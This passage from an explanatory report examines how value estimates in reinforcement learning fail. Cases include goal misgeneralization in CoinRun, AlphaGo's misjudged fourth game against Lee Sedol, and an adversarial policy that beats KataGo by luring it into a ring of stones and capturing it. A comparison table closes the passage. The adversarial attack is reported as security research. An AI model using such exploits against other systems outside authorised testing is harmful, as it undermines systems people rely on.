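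The experiment clearly shows that the critic's estimates don't predict what the agent will do. It is harder to establish whether the actor has a goal of its own. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the policy never had to act after that point. An agent that presses "right" out of habit would behave the same way as one that has the goal of getting as far right as possible.

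The actor may also respond to the coin a little. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. This would be another difference from the critic, whose average estimate was the same with and without the coin.

### Confidence before a loss at Go

In Go, a program's value estimate is its estimated probability of winning. The strongest programs use this estimate to search for moves, so an error in it can directly cause a loss, unlike an error in a PPO critic's output. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional player Lee Sedol four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee played an unexpected move, move 78. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter at the time that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the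 estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

The estimate dropped about eight moves after the mistake, so an observer who assumed they happened together would have blamed the wrong move. The 70% estimate may not have been far wrong, because a player with a 70% chance of winning loses three games in ten. To judge such an estimate, researchers need to compare the predicted and actual shares of wins across many positions with similar estimates.

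KataGo, another Go program, lost often enough that its games provide clearer evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Amateurs can beat this opponent, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

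In the lost games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung widely back and forth before KataGo lost. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an estimate of 99% before a defeat gives a loss of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an estimate of 50%.

KataGo's value network had learned to predict the winners of games KataGo played against itself. A copy of KataGo would probably have the same blind spot and wouldn't capture the ring, so an estimate of 99% may be about right for such a game. Against an opponent that knows the trick, the true value is close to zero. The opponent's network had trained on games like these, and its estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. An observer who could see both networks' estimates could have treated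 their disagreement as a warning.

Training KataGo on the trick only partly protected it. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from positions where the trick was under way. A later version won all 50 games against the original opponent, even with very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The opponent still relied on capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

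### Comparing the environments

The table places these cases beside the pole-balancing, Ninja, Crafter and robot estimates.

| Environment | What the estimate tracked | How researchers checked it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, critic without a clock | The average value over an episode | Pardo and colleagues compared it with the known true value | It was almost the same with 1,000 steps left as with one |
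| Ninja, 200 training levels | Probably the length or difficulty of memorised levels | Raileanu and Fergus compared value curves and opening frames | The memorised information doesn't apply to new levels |
| Crafter | Rewards expected over the next few hundred steps | Naderi and colleagues edited the agent's observations | It was near zero for much of the episode, however long the agent went on to live |
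| Atari, Q-learning | The discounted score, plus an upward bias | van Hasselt and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues compared it with actual returns | It was too high in all 49 games for DQN and in 56 of 57 for Double DQN |
| Walker2d, PPO | The critic's own training target | Ilyas and colleagues compared it with returns on new data | It was about 50% off |
| Maths problems, language model | The chance of a correct answer, perhaps mainly the problem's difficulty | Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step | It ranked possible next steps little better than chance |
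| CoinRun, coin moved | Closeness to the end wall | Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin | It was high where no reward followed |
| Real robots, RynnValue | Seconds until the task is complete | Liang and colleagues compared it with annotated videos of failures | It missed about half of the setbacks, and most of those it predicted weren't real |
| Go, AlphaGo's fourth game | The chance of winning | Hassabis compared it with the course of the game | It fell about eight moves after the mistake |
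| Go, KataGo against a trained opponent | The chance of winning against a copy of itself | Wang and colleagues compared it with the results of the games | It stayed above 99% for most of a lost game |
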